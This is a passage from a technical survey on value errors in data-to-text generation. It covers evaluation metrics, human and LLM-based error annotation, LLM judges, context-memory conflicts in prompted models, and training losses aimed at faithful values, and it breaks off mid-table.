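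PARENT is much weaker against values from the wrong row, because it checks whether a word occurs in the table but not which slot or place the word belongs to. For example, the reference might be "Valero is a gas station 2 miles away at 200 Alester Ave" and the output might have "5 miles" instead. If the metric compares the output with the whole eight-row table, "5" gets full credit because it is the distance to the hospital, and the output's precision is 0.96, although its BLEU is only 0.735. Comparing the output with the Valero row alone lowers the precision to 0.87.

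Parikh and colleagues adapted PARENT for ToTTo so that an output gets the extra reward for covering the table only if it covers highlighted cells. Precision still uses the whole table, so a number from an irrelevant row can get credit.

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on 1,100 biography records and 16 generators, and it matched people's preferences better than earlier metrics. But people were judging naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together, so this doesn't show that PARENT detects wrong values. Metrics based on extracted facts did about as well in the same comparison, so the extraction model was good enough to compare systems despite an F-score of only 35.1%.

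### Checking entailment in both directions

An entailment model can take account of how the words fit together. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned each fact in a record into a sentence with a simple template, such as "Blue Spice is a pub". They then ran two checks with RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to recognise entailment:

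- To find omissions, the model judges whether the generated text entails each fact.
- To find additions, it judges whether all the facts together entail the generated text.

A check fails unless entailment is the most probable of the three answers (entailment, contradiction and neutral). For a record that describes Blue Spice as a riverside pub, one system wrote "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The text doesn't mention a pub, and the record doesn't mention children, so both checks fail.

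"Valero is 4 miles away" should also fail both checks, because the text doesn't entail the true distance and the record doesn't entail the false one. The method has no separate category for wrong values, so it would report this error as an omission and an addition. It should also reject a text that gives Valero the hospital's address, without assuming that a gas station has only one address, because a neutral result is enough to fail.

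Dušek and Kasner compared the method with the pattern-matching script on the texts that experts had marked. The published rates imply the following counts:

| Texts | Method | Faulty texts caught | Correct texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| System outputs | Patterns | 38 of 38 | 2 of 362 |
| System outputs | Entailment | 36 of 38 | 7 of 362 |
| Human-written | Patterns | 80 of 80 | 23 of 120 |
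| Human-written | Entailment | 50 of 80 | 30 of 120 |

On the system outputs, this gives an accuracy of 99.5% for the patterns and 97.8% for entailment. Both figures are less impressive than they look, since calling every output correct would give 90.5%. These outputs also contain no wrong values. On the human-written texts, one slot value, which says that a place is a restaurant, caused most of the missed errors. With that value excluded, entailment caught 97.6% of the faulty texts.

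On a larger set of restaurant outputs, the method and the script agreed on whether a text had an error in 93.3% of cases. On WebNLG, whose facts are more varied, the method agreed with human ratings in 77.5%. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset. The entailment method was right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases, so its true accuracy is probably higher. In one case, the script had no pattern for "for all the family" and marked the restaurant's family-friendliness as missing from the text.

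The model Dušek and Kasner used sometimes falsely flagged a number in a different format as an omission, and it wrongly rejected "cheap" as a description of "less than £20". They did not measure separately how often it detected wrong numbers. The method also gives one verdict for the whole text, so it can't show whether a text with an error has one wrong value or four.

### Marking errors by hand

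*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a careful human procedure that researchers can use to test cheaper methods. Annotators read a computer-generated basketball story, mark each error, correct it and assign it to a category. The main categories are wrong numbers, wrong names (including days of the week), other wrong words, and phrases that mislead in context. Three people annotate each story, and the researchers combine their annotations by majority vote.

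Finding suitable annotators was difficult. Thomson and Reiter advertised on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and tested candidates on a story whose errors the researchers already knew. Candidates had to find at least 70% of the errors to pass. Of the 18 who took the test, 10 made no effort and four tried but failed. One passed but did no further work, and the other three did the main task. Each earned $8 per story for about 25 minutes of work. Annotating a 300-word story cost about $30 including fees, and also took half an hour of a researcher's time.

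The annotators found 418 errors in 21 stories by three neural systems, or about 20 per story. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers and 105 were wrong names. Agreement on the type of error was good, with a kappa of 0.79, but all three annotators agreed on only 124 of the 184 number errors. For another 42, one annotator marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter concluded that in most such cases the annotator had missed a real error. Even people who follow basketball and have passed a test overlook wrong numbers, so there is good reason to use three annotators.

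The count also depends on a rule for errors that can be marked in more than one way. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds, and the story gives Hill's numbers to Williams. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name, and the instructions require the smaller count. By the same rule, "Valero is at 899 Ames Ct, 5 miles away" has one error, because replacing "Valero" with the hospital's name would make it true, but the SER counts two wrong values.

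Thomson and Reiter used these annotations to test an extended version of the extraction metric. The metric found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. Because it can't detect other types, it found only about a quarter of all 418 errors. When it reported a wrong number, the annotators had also marked a wrong number there 57% of the time. For names, the figure was 76%. Earlier papers, including *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation*, had reported scores above 90% on this metric. The three systems in this test averaged between 15 and 21 errors per story.

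The metric misses many errors because a story can state facts in a form that the table doesn't use. One story said that the Raptors had outscored the Heat 64–52 in the first half, but the table had scores only for quarters and whole games. Another gave a player 37 points over two games. The real total was 33, but the table covered only one game. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) adds that the extraction model is trained only on facts that are in the data, never on invented ones.

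### False in the world or not in the data

Thomson and Reiter counted a statement as an error if it was false in the real world, even if the system had no data about it. For example, one story said that the Suns' next game was away to the Boston Celtics. The system had generated this without any data about the next game. If the Suns had played in Boston next, the statement would not have counted as an error.

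Thomson and Reiter believe this definition is closer to what users want. It is also easier for annotators, who can look up a game on any website without having to know what each system received as input. The stricter alternative can seem pedantic, since it would reject "in Memphis" if the data show only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, even though the phrase is nearly always true. Thomson and colleagues point out that a neural model could learn this guess from its references. They also found that statements nobody could check were almost always false when a neural system had written them, so lucky guesses rarely affect the count.

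However, checking against the world can count mistakes in the data as generator errors, such as an out-of-date address that the generator copied correctly. Someone improving the generator needs to know that it copied the address correctly, while a driver needs to know that the address is wrong. Both definitions count an error when the record is right and the text contradicts it, as in the sentence with the hospital's address.

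In some tests, errors can only be judged against the input record. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) evaluated systems from several teams on three kinds of data. Some records were factual, some described fictional people and things, and in others the organisers had swapped in a different name. One of these altered records gave 1961, Barack Obama's birth year, as Lady Gaga's. If a system given that record writes Lady Gaga's real birth year, the statement is true, but the system has ignored its input.

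People rated the texts from 1 to 7 on whether they contained only information from the record. The system with the highest overall average scored 5.88 on factual records, 5.33 on altered ones and 5.76 on fictional ones. Its score therefore fell more when records contradicted common knowledge than when they were unfamiliar. This would make sense if the language model's knowledge interfered with its use of the record, but the raters' knowledge may also have influenced their scores.

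### Language models as annotators

Thomson and Reiter planned a shared task, held in 2021, to find faster and cheaper alternatives to their full annotation procedure. Participants could propose an automatic metric or a simpler human procedure, and were judged on how closely their results matched the full annotations. Most automatic error markers from that period were smaller language models fine-tuned for the purpose. A large language model needs only written instructions, so it can apply new error categories without more training.

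In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues compared six large language models with human annotators on 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Each model received the data, the text and the annotation guidelines, and had to return the exact words, a category and a reason for every error. The categories included contradictions, uncheckable statements and misleading statements. The researchers tested 230 people to select the human annotators, and 50 passed.

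The researchers compared the passages a model marked with those a person marked, counting the overlapping characters where both had assigned the same category. F1 ranged from 0.18 for Llama 3.3 to 0.33 for o3-mini. These scores are low, but the strongest models mostly agreed with people at least as well as two people agreed with each other.

Since human annotations were clearly not a reliable standard, the researchers also judged a sample from each side themselves:

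| Annotations of data-to-text outputs | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partially correct | 14 | 4 |
| Real problem, wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 108 | 108 |

By this count, the models were about as accurate as people who had passed a test. The six models ranged from 5 correct annotations out of 18 for GPT-4o to 12 out of 18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers took the same number of annotations from each category for each model, so rare categories are overrepresented. The figures are therefore not overall error rates, and they don't show how many errors the models missed. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

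The models made some mistakes with numbers, such as marking rounded values as misleading although the guidelines allowed rounding in weather forecasts. One model reported that wind speeds were missing from data that included them. Kasner and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for omissions, because a text contains no words to mark where a value is missing. The method's main advantage is its lower cost. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with people and $3.60 with o3-mini.

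### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can also give a text an overall score instead of marking its errors. In the GEM shared task, four language models received the same instructions as the human raters, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. The table shows the English results on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score means fewer additions or omissions.

| System | Additions, people | Additions, LLMs | Omissions, people | Omissions, LLMs |
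|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.66 | 6.80 | 5.89 | 6.85 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.60 | 6.83 | 5.58 | 6.57 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.31 | 6.74 | 5.43 | 6.56 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.24 | 6.73 | 5.57 | 6.78 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.56 | 6.60 | 4.73 | 6.19 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.31 | 5.92 | 4.47 | 5.46 |

The language models gave every system a higher score than people did, and they often gave the maximum of 7. They also scored some systems closer together. For additions, people rated OSU-CompLing 1.10 points below SaarLST, but the language models rated it only 0.20 below.

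Language models and people ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for both additions and omissions. For individual English texts, most correlations were only between 0.4 and 0.5. As with the contradiction detector, the two agreed much more about systems than about single texts. A developer could reasonably use a language model judge to choose between two generators, but an average score of 6.8 out of 7 is not evidence that a generator's values are safe to use unchecked.

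Neither scale has a separate score for wrong values. "Valero is 5 miles away" leaves out the right distance and adds a wrong one, so it should lose points on both scales, but a judge might deduct points on only one.

A language model is not always wrong when it scores a system higher than people do. RDFpyrealb, which uses only rules, got the lowest scores for grammar and fluency from both people and language models. The language models ranked it higher for accuracy than people did, and Sedoc and colleagues suggest that its awkward sentences may have lowered people's accuracy ratings too. If so, the language models were better at judging the facts separately from the prose.

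## Value errors in prompted large language models

A developer can use a general large language model to describe records without training it on pairs of records and texts. The developer puts the record in the prompt as text, often in a standard format such as JSON or CSV, with an instruction to describe it. The model then writes the values token by token, without a separate copy mechanism, row retriever or placeholders. Its attention layers can copy a value such as "200 Alester Ave" from the prompt into the reply, but no component guarantees that they will.

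Prompting removes one cause of errors, because the large language model has no task-specific references whose omissions and additions it could imitate. Conflicts between the record and what the model has learned about real places, people and events become a more important cause. Researchers call these context–memory conflicts. For example, Stanford Children's Health is a real organisation, but its address in the car-assistant table is random.

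A simplified calculation shows when memory would win. Suppose a record gives 2013 as the year of a battle that took place in 1620, and each year is a single token. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If *c* is the score of "2013", which comes from the record, and *m* is the score of "1620", which comes from memory, then

$$\frac{P(2013)}{P(1620)}=e^{\,c-m}$$

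If *c* is 6 and *m* is 3, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the year in the record. For a more famous battle, *m* might be 7, and the remembered year would be 2.7 times as likely as the one in the record. Real models don't separate the two influences this neatly, but the calculation shows how a model could copy obscure dates reliably and still get famous ones wrong. For the distance to a gas station, memory has little influence, and the more likely error is a distance copied from another row.

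### GPT-3.5 on true and altered records

In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) tested whether a model's knowledge interferes with its use of a record. They took 70 sets of seven connected facts about people from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and made two altered copies of each set. In the counterfactual copy, they replaced names and values with real ones of the same type. In the fictional copy, they used names that GPT-3 had invented. GPT-3.5 then wrote sentences from all 210 sets.

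Crowd workers hardly agreed on which facts the texts stated (a kappa of 0.016), so the researchers checked all 1,470 facts themselves, 490 of each kind.

| Records | Stated | Left out | Contradicted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

Contradictions were most common with true records. If memory often overrode the record, they should have been most common with counterfactual ones. The combined number of omissions and contradictions barely changed across the three record types (19, 20 and 22), but true records had more contradictions and fictional ones had more omissions. The follow-up tests found clear differences only between true and fictional records, and with 38 contradictions in total, a few texts could change this pattern.

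Added information was about equally common in all three conditions. A typical addition was that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent, which is a stock phrase in obituaries.

Some confusion came from the property names. In pilot tests, GPT-3.5 often mixed up who was whose mother when the property was called "mother", so the researchers renamed it "has mother". The crowd workers had also mixed up mother and child.

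### New records for five tasks

Well-known test sets may be in a model's training data, so for *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Dušek and Kasner downloaded new records from public data services between November 2023 and January 2024. They used 100 test records for each of five tasks: weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for charts of health data, and short descriptions of Wikidata entities. They prompted three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and, for comparison, GPT-3.5. They instructed the models to add nothing to the data.

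There were no reference texts, so annotators compared each output with its input data. They marked words as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or "other", which included grammar and style problems.

More than 80% of the open models' outputs contained at least one error. Human annotators found errors in 76% to 86% of outputs, depending on the model, while GPT-4, which annotated the same texts, marked errors in 89% to 94%. GPT-3.5 made an error in 60% to 75% of its outputs. A single uncheckable remark or clumsy phrase counted as an error, so these are not rates of wrong values. However, each open model contradicted the data more than twice per text on average.

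The number of errors varied widely by task. In the Wikidata descriptions, human annotators found 0.11 contradictions and 1.01 statements they couldn't check per text. The weather forecasts, which were the longest texts, averaged more than eight errors.

Dušek and Kasner also noticed two ways in which the prompt itself could cause wrong values. If the data gave a wind speed without a unit, a model would guess one, and a number in metres per second could turn into kilometres per hour. The researchers added the missing units before the main test. They also tried including an example text in the prompt, but the models then used names from the example when describing other records. That is a close relative of the wrong-row error, with the value coming from a different record altogether. (The diffusion models tested on ToTTo likewise became less faithful when their prompts contained examples.)

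### Restating a value and calculating with it

A model can be reliable at one kind of statement and poor at others. "Valero is 2 miles away" restates a value, while "Valero is closer than the hospital" requires comparing two distances, and "Temperatures will range from 5 to 11 degrees" requires finding the lowest and highest of many numbers.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* repeated the five tasks with the newer models GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B. GPT-5.1 marked the errors. The table shows the average input length and the percentage of texts with at least one statement that contradicts the data.

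| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entities | 122 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ice hockey | 335 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Phones | 1,280 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Weather | 3,294 | 29 | 83 | 93 |
| Health charts | 3,742 | 21 | 48 | 53 |

GPT-4.1 almost never contradicted the data on the first three tasks, where a text can mostly restate its input. But even GPT-4.1 contradicted the data in more than a fifth of the weather forecasts and chart captions, which have to summarise a long series of numbers.

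Calculation is a plausible reason for the gap, but the two harder tasks also have the longest inputs. Length alone seems unlikely to explain it, because the phone records are about ten times as long as the Wikidata records but led to about as few contradictions. The structure of the weather data could also explain the gap, because the same fields repeat for every point in time. A model that reports Wednesday's rain as Tuesday's has made a wrong-row error without calculating anything. The label "incorrect fact" covers errors from all of these causes, so the results can't separate them.

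The figures also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the Qwen3-32B texts and found the same pattern, but with more contradictions on the harder tasks (96% for weather and 67% for charts). Only GPT-5.1 judged the GPT-4.1 texts. Both models come from the same company, and judges may favour models related to them.

Most of GPT-4.1's remaining errors on the easier tasks were additions. GPT-5.1, one of the two models used as judges, flagged uncheckable statements in 57% of GPT-4.1's phone descriptions. The judges' counts for this category differed widely, though. For Qwen3-32B's phone descriptions, GPT-5.1 flagged uncheckable statements in 29% of texts and Gemini in 3%. The counts of contradictions are more trustworthy, and both judges flagged contradictions in 3% to 4% of those descriptions.

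### Records that contradict what a model remembers

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, returned to the question of memory with newer models and far more data. They had a language model turn questions and answers about local Czech and Slovak topics into 1,023 true records of one to nine facts each. For most of these, they also made a counterfactual version, by swapping in other names and values of the same type, and a fictional version with invented ones, which gave 2,847 records in total.

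Nine open models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 122B, described every record in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which is related to Czech and Slovak and has about 25,000 speakers. This produced 102,492 texts. The models were instructed to include every fact, make no inferences and keep all numbers and dates exactly as given, so the study tests how well they restate values rather than calculate them.

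The language model Kimi K3 rated each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. A single wrong value in an otherwise correct text should lower the rating by one point, but so should an omission. The two language columns average over all record types, and the record-type columns average over all four languages.

| Models | English | Upper Sorbian | True | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
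| Large (2) | 4.97 | 4.85 | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium (4) | 4.94 | 4.29 | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small (3) | 4.70 | 1.43 | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.87 | 3.46 | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Larger models were generally more faithful, though Gemma 4 31B (4.94) scored slightly above Qwen3.5 122B (4.90). The small models scored low largely because they often failed to write Upper Sorbian at all. In English, the gap between large and small models is only 0.27 points. Since any error should lower a text's score by at least a point, the large models' English average of 4.97 means that Kimi K3 found errors in at most about 3% of their English texts.

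Counterfactual records lowered faithfulness by just 0.049 points on average. That could mean that one text in twenty lost a point, or that one in eighty fell from 5 to 1. Fluency fell slightly more, by 0.071, so some of the difficulty may be in phrasing strange combinations of facts.

In some individual errors, the model does seem to have followed facts it had memorized instead of the record. When a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

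Kochelka and colleagues then added a paragraph to the prompt telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it seemed false. This didn't help; the average score fell by 0.012, and nearly half of the texts didn't change. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.188, although the researchers attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian.

The small penalty doesn't show that memory is harmless for well-known facts. The researchers chose local topics partly because models know less about them. When asked to classify the records as true, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the small ones were right 33% to 36% of the time, about chance level. A model that doesn't know the true date of an event can't substitute it for the false one. In the earlier formula, *m* was probably low for most of these records, though the Battle of White Mountain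 may be an exception.

Classification and faithfulness also seem to be fairly separate abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, run as an additional generator, classified 49% of the records correctly, but its faithfulness differed by only 0.03 points across the three types.

### Kinds of error in the same study

The next table shows the percentage of texts in which Kimi K3 found each kind of error. Its columns are based on each model's own classification of the record, right or wrong.

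| Error | Large: true | Large: fictional | Large: counterfactual | Small: true | Small: fictional | Small: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language or copied input | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 34.6 |
| Unsupported information | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Reversed relation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Missing fact | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
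| Wrong relation | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Wrong entity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The large models produced a wrong entity, the category closest to a value error, in fewer than 1% of texts. Wrong relations were about as rare, at 0.7% to 1.3%. In a wrong relation, the names are right but the text connects them wrongly, as in a sentence that gives Valero the hospital's address.

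The small models added unsupported information far more often to records they labeled fictional. But one model, Tiny Aya, produced about four-fifths of those labels, so the result for fictional records mostly reflects that model's output. It is weak evidence that labeling a record fictional leads to more additions.

### How a weaker judge enlarged the effect

The penalty of 0.049 depends on the choice of judge. Kochelka and colleagues rated 540 texts themselves and used the ratings to refine the instructions for an LLM judge, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. They later rated 108 more texts as a fresh test. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. DeepSeek's agreement with the human ratings was 0.555 on the first set and 0.350 on the second. Kimi K3 scored 0.712 and 0.711. Claude Opus 5 had the highest agreement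 on both sets but was too expensive to run on all the texts.

The counterfactual penalty was 0.177 with DeepSeek as the judge, 3.6 times the figure with Kimi judging the same outputs. The judges differed even more on particular errors. In the large models' texts about records they considered counterfactual, DeepSeek flagged unsupported information in 10.7% of cases and Kimi in 0.7%.

If a judge scores text from counterfactual records more harshly than text from true ones, the generator looks worse at handling counterfactual records. This bias was not obvious from DeepSeek's overall scores on the first set, 81% of which were within one point of the human scores.

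It is less clear why DeepSeek was harsher. When the researchers told it which type of record it was judging, its scores for counterfactual texts rose by 0.25 and those for true texts barely changed. This suggests that it had been lowering scores for false texts, although it was instructed not to. But the extra information also lowered its agreement with people. In a separate check, DeepSeek judged 45% of the counterfactual sentences to be true, so it often hadn't recognised the falsehoods for which it seemed to be lowering scores.

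Kimi K3's scores were also biased toward true records. They were higher than the human ratings by 0.35 points for true records but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty. It can't be subtracted directly from the penalty because the human-rated sample contains more difficult texts than the full set. Still, the remaining effect could come entirely from the judge. Even judges that rank systems much as people do, like those Sedoc and colleagues tested, can distort a comparison between types of record.

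### Longer records and newer models

A record of nine facts is short for current models. In *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025) built records of 8 to 69 facts about cities and people. They evaluated texts that models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated from 21 of these records. Two language models rated the texts on a scale from 1 to 7.

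The strongest models' scores fell only moderately as the records grew. These models had more trouble avoiding additions than omissions, and a rule-based system and a human writer did as well or better on additions. To check the judges, Osuji and colleagues cut 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences from the human texts, and the scores for omissions fell accordingly. But the judges also rated the language models' English as more fluent than a native speaker's, and the researchers suspect the judges were biased towards their own output.

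This is encouraging for long records, but it doesn't include a count of wrong values. The records also contain little that a model could confuse. Each is about a single city or person, and the researchers allowed at most three facts with the same property. By contrast, a table of 300 gas stations has 300 addresses and 300 distances, many of them nearly alike.

None of these studies tests that situation, and none uses the strongest models available at the end of 2026 as generators. Kochelka and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as judges, and ran their generators with step-by-step reasoning off or set to low. The figure of over 80% comes from three small models from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The 3% figure for short English records also can't be applied to a table of 300 gas stations.

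## Training losses and rewards aimed at correct values

A developer who can train a model, not just prompt it, can change what training penalises. The ordinary log loss treats the "2" in "2 miles away" like any other token, and researchers have tried many extra loss terms and rewards meant to make the content more accurate. A useful way to compare them is to check whether the penalty rises when a model prefers "5 miles" to "2 miles" for Valero. For several of these methods it doesn't, either because the calculation ignores digits or because it uses the reference text instead of the model's output.

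### Tracking the slots still to be expressed

SC-LSTM, which did badly on the restaurant data, comes from Wen and colleagues, who designed it to stop a generator from dropping or repeating slots. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network that works through a text token by token and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each token to the next. Wen and colleagues added a second list, *d*, with one entry for each slot the sentence has to express. For the Valero record, the four entries for name, type, address and distance would start at 1. After each token, the model updates the list:

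$$r_t=\sigma(W_w w_t+\alpha W_h h_{t-1}),\qquad d_t=r_t\odot d_{t-1}$$

Here *w*ₜ is the latest token, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state, *W*<sub>w</sub> and *W*<sub>h</sub> are learned weights, and α is a constant. The function σ turns each result into a gate value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so an entry can only shrink. When the model writes "[address]", the gate value for the address should fall to near 0, and that entry then stays near 0 for the rest of the sentence.

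The training loss adds two terms to the log loss *L*:

$$F=L+\lVert d_T\rVert+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta\,\xi^{\lVert d_{t+1}-d_t\rVert}$$

The second term is the length of the list after the last token. It is 0 if every slot is off and 1 if only the distance is still on. The third term discourages the model from switching off several slots at once. Without it, the model could reduce the second term to 0 by switching off every slot at the first word. Wen and colleagues set η to 0.0001 and ξ to 100, so switching off one slot adds 0.01 to the loss. If the double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length, switching off all four slots at one token adds 1, compared with 0.04 for switching them off at four different tokens.

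None of this depends on the values. The training texts contain placeholders, so "2 miles" and "5 miles" both appear as "[distance]" and close the same gate. Removing the placeholders wouldn't help much, because either value would still signal that the sentence has given a distance. The exceptions are yes-or-no slots, such as whether a restaurant allows children, which have no placeholder. The model has to generate the wording for these values itself, and in one example it correctly generates "does not allow children" for a café.

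The second term also has a weakness when references are incomplete. During training, the network receives the reference text as input, not its own output. If a reference leaves out the distance, the term still pushes the distance entry towards 0, which may teach the gate to close when no distance has appeared. This could explain SC-LSTM's many omissions on the original restaurant data, but the model made nearly as many after the data was cleaned, so incomplete references can't be the main cause.

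The model did much better on Wen and colleagues' own data, which has about 5,000 replies each for restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. The table shows the percentage of missing and redundant slots.

| Generator | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without gates | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| LSTM with a hand-written rule for the gates | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| SC-LSTM | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| SC-LSTM with two layers | 0.46 | 0.41 |
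| Hand-written generator | 0 | 0 |

A simple rule that switches a slot off once its placeholder appears did as well as the learned gates for restaurants, but the learned gates halved the errors for hotels. These figures don't show what the gates achieve alone, because each neural system generated 20 candidates and kept the best five, using a score that heavily penalised missing and redundant slots. Wen and colleagues also didn't test the two loss terms separately from the gates.

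### Recovering the record from the hidden states

If a text expresses a record fully, it should be possible to work out the record from the text. Wiseman and colleagues turned this idea into a loss for their basketball reports. They cut the sequence of hidden states into blocks and trained a small extra network to predict *K* facts from each block. A fact *r* consists of an entity, a type and a value, such as (Valero, distance, 2 miles). For a block *b* and a table *s*, the loss is

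$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_{r\in s}\big[-\log p_k(r\mid b)\big]$$

where *p*ₖ(*r* | *b*) is the product of the probabilities that the *k*th prediction gives to the three parts of the fact. (The formula in the paper has the minus sign outside the minimum, which would select the least probable fact. The version here follows the paper's description.)

If the extra network gives a probability of 0.9 to each of "Valero", "distance" and "2 miles", the product is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. If it instead gives 0.9 to "5 miles" and 0.05 to "2 miles", the best match in the table has a probability of 0.04 and the loss is 3.2. So the loss penalises a hidden state that combines Valero with the hospital's distance. But the loss is the minimum over all facts in the table, so if the network predicts the hospital's name as well, all three parts match a real fact and the loss falls back to 0.32, even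 though the sentence is about Valero.

A larger problem is that the loss can make the model encode the correct fact in its hidden states, but doesn't measure which number the model then writes. Those hidden states come from reading the reference, which already gives the correct distance.

The next table shows the results for the basketball reports. The first two columns give the percentage of extracted facts that were in the data. For the first column, the model always took the most probable token, and for the second, it kept the five best partial texts at each step. The last two columns give the numbers of supported and contradicted facts per sentence that crowd workers counted in texts generated by the first method. TVD is a further term, which penalises differences between the *K* predictions.

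| Model | Facts in data, 1 text (%) | Facts in data, 5 texts (%) | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint copy | 47.6 | 47.0 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| With reconstruction | 57.8 | 62.1 | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| With reconstruction and TVD | 60.7 | 57.5 | 2.43 | 1.16 |
| Conditional copy | 68.9 | 71.1 | 3.05 | 1.48 |

Reconstruction raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, one of the larger gains from any loss of this kind, but the conditional copy model did better on the automatic measure without it. The two approaches were closer on the workers' counts. The share of contradicted facts fell from 58% to 32% with reconstruction and TVD, and was 33% with conditional copying.

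The conditional copy model's accuracy comes partly from its training loss, which Wiseman and colleagues describe as word-level reconstruction. When a reference contains a number, this loss rewards the model for copying from a cell that holds the same number and belongs to an entity named in the same sentence. In "Valero is 2 miles away", only Valero's distance qualifies. In a sentence about the hospital, the 5 miles to Willows Market would not qualify because it belongs to a different entity. The memory pointer network lacked this condition, so it could learn to point to Willows Market. The conditional copy model's loss does penalize writing "5 miles" in place of "2 miles", because it specifies which cell the model should have used.

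*Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) describes a later system that reconstructs only the facts selected for the text, so a fact from another row should no longer count as a match. It reconstructs every field of each fact in turn. Another loss term uses the average probability of all the fields to stop the extra network from concentrating on a few frequent elements. The log loss has the same dilution problem, since a common label such as "points" is much easier to predict than a particular score.

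### Matching the words of the table and the text

In *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared the table and the text as collections of word vectors. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 250,000 pairs of tables and short biographies. Their loss has three terms:

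$$L=L_{\text{mle}}+\lambda L_{\text{disagree}}+\gamma L_{\text{OT}}$$

*L*<sub>mle</sub> is the ordinary log loss, and λ and γ set the weight of the other two terms. *L*<sub>disagree</sub> averages the vectors of the table and those of the reference text, and takes the squared distance between the two averages:

$$L_{\text{disagree}}=\lVert \hat V_{\text{table}}-\hat V_{\text{text}}\rVert^2$$

This can teach the model to represent a table and its description similarly, but it can't penalize a wrong distance in the output, because the output isn't part of the calculation. Even if the output were included, the error would have little effect, because "2" and "5" have similar vectors. Ignoring any change in the vectors of neighbouring words, replacing "2" with "5" in a 12-word sentence moves the average word vector by one twelfth of the difference between the two.

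*L*<sub>OT</sub> does use the text the model generates. OT stands for optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the goods are the nouns in the table, which have to be moved to the nouns in the text:

$$L_{\text{OT}}=\min_{U}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}U_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(x_i,y_j)\big)$$

*U*ᵢⱼ is the amount moved from table noun *x*ᵢ to text noun *y*ⱼ, and moving it adds little to the loss if the two nouns have similar vectors. If a noun in either the table or the text has no counterpart in the other, some of the amount has to move between nouns with dissimilar vectors, so the loss penalizes both omissions and additions. Choosing a single word at each step would block the training signal, so Wang and colleagues used a weighted mixture of word vectors instead.

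Faithfulness was measured with PARENT-T, a version of PARENT that compares a text only with the table. It combines the share of the text's words that occur in the table with a measure of how much of the table the text covers.

| Version of the model | PARENT-T |
|---|---|
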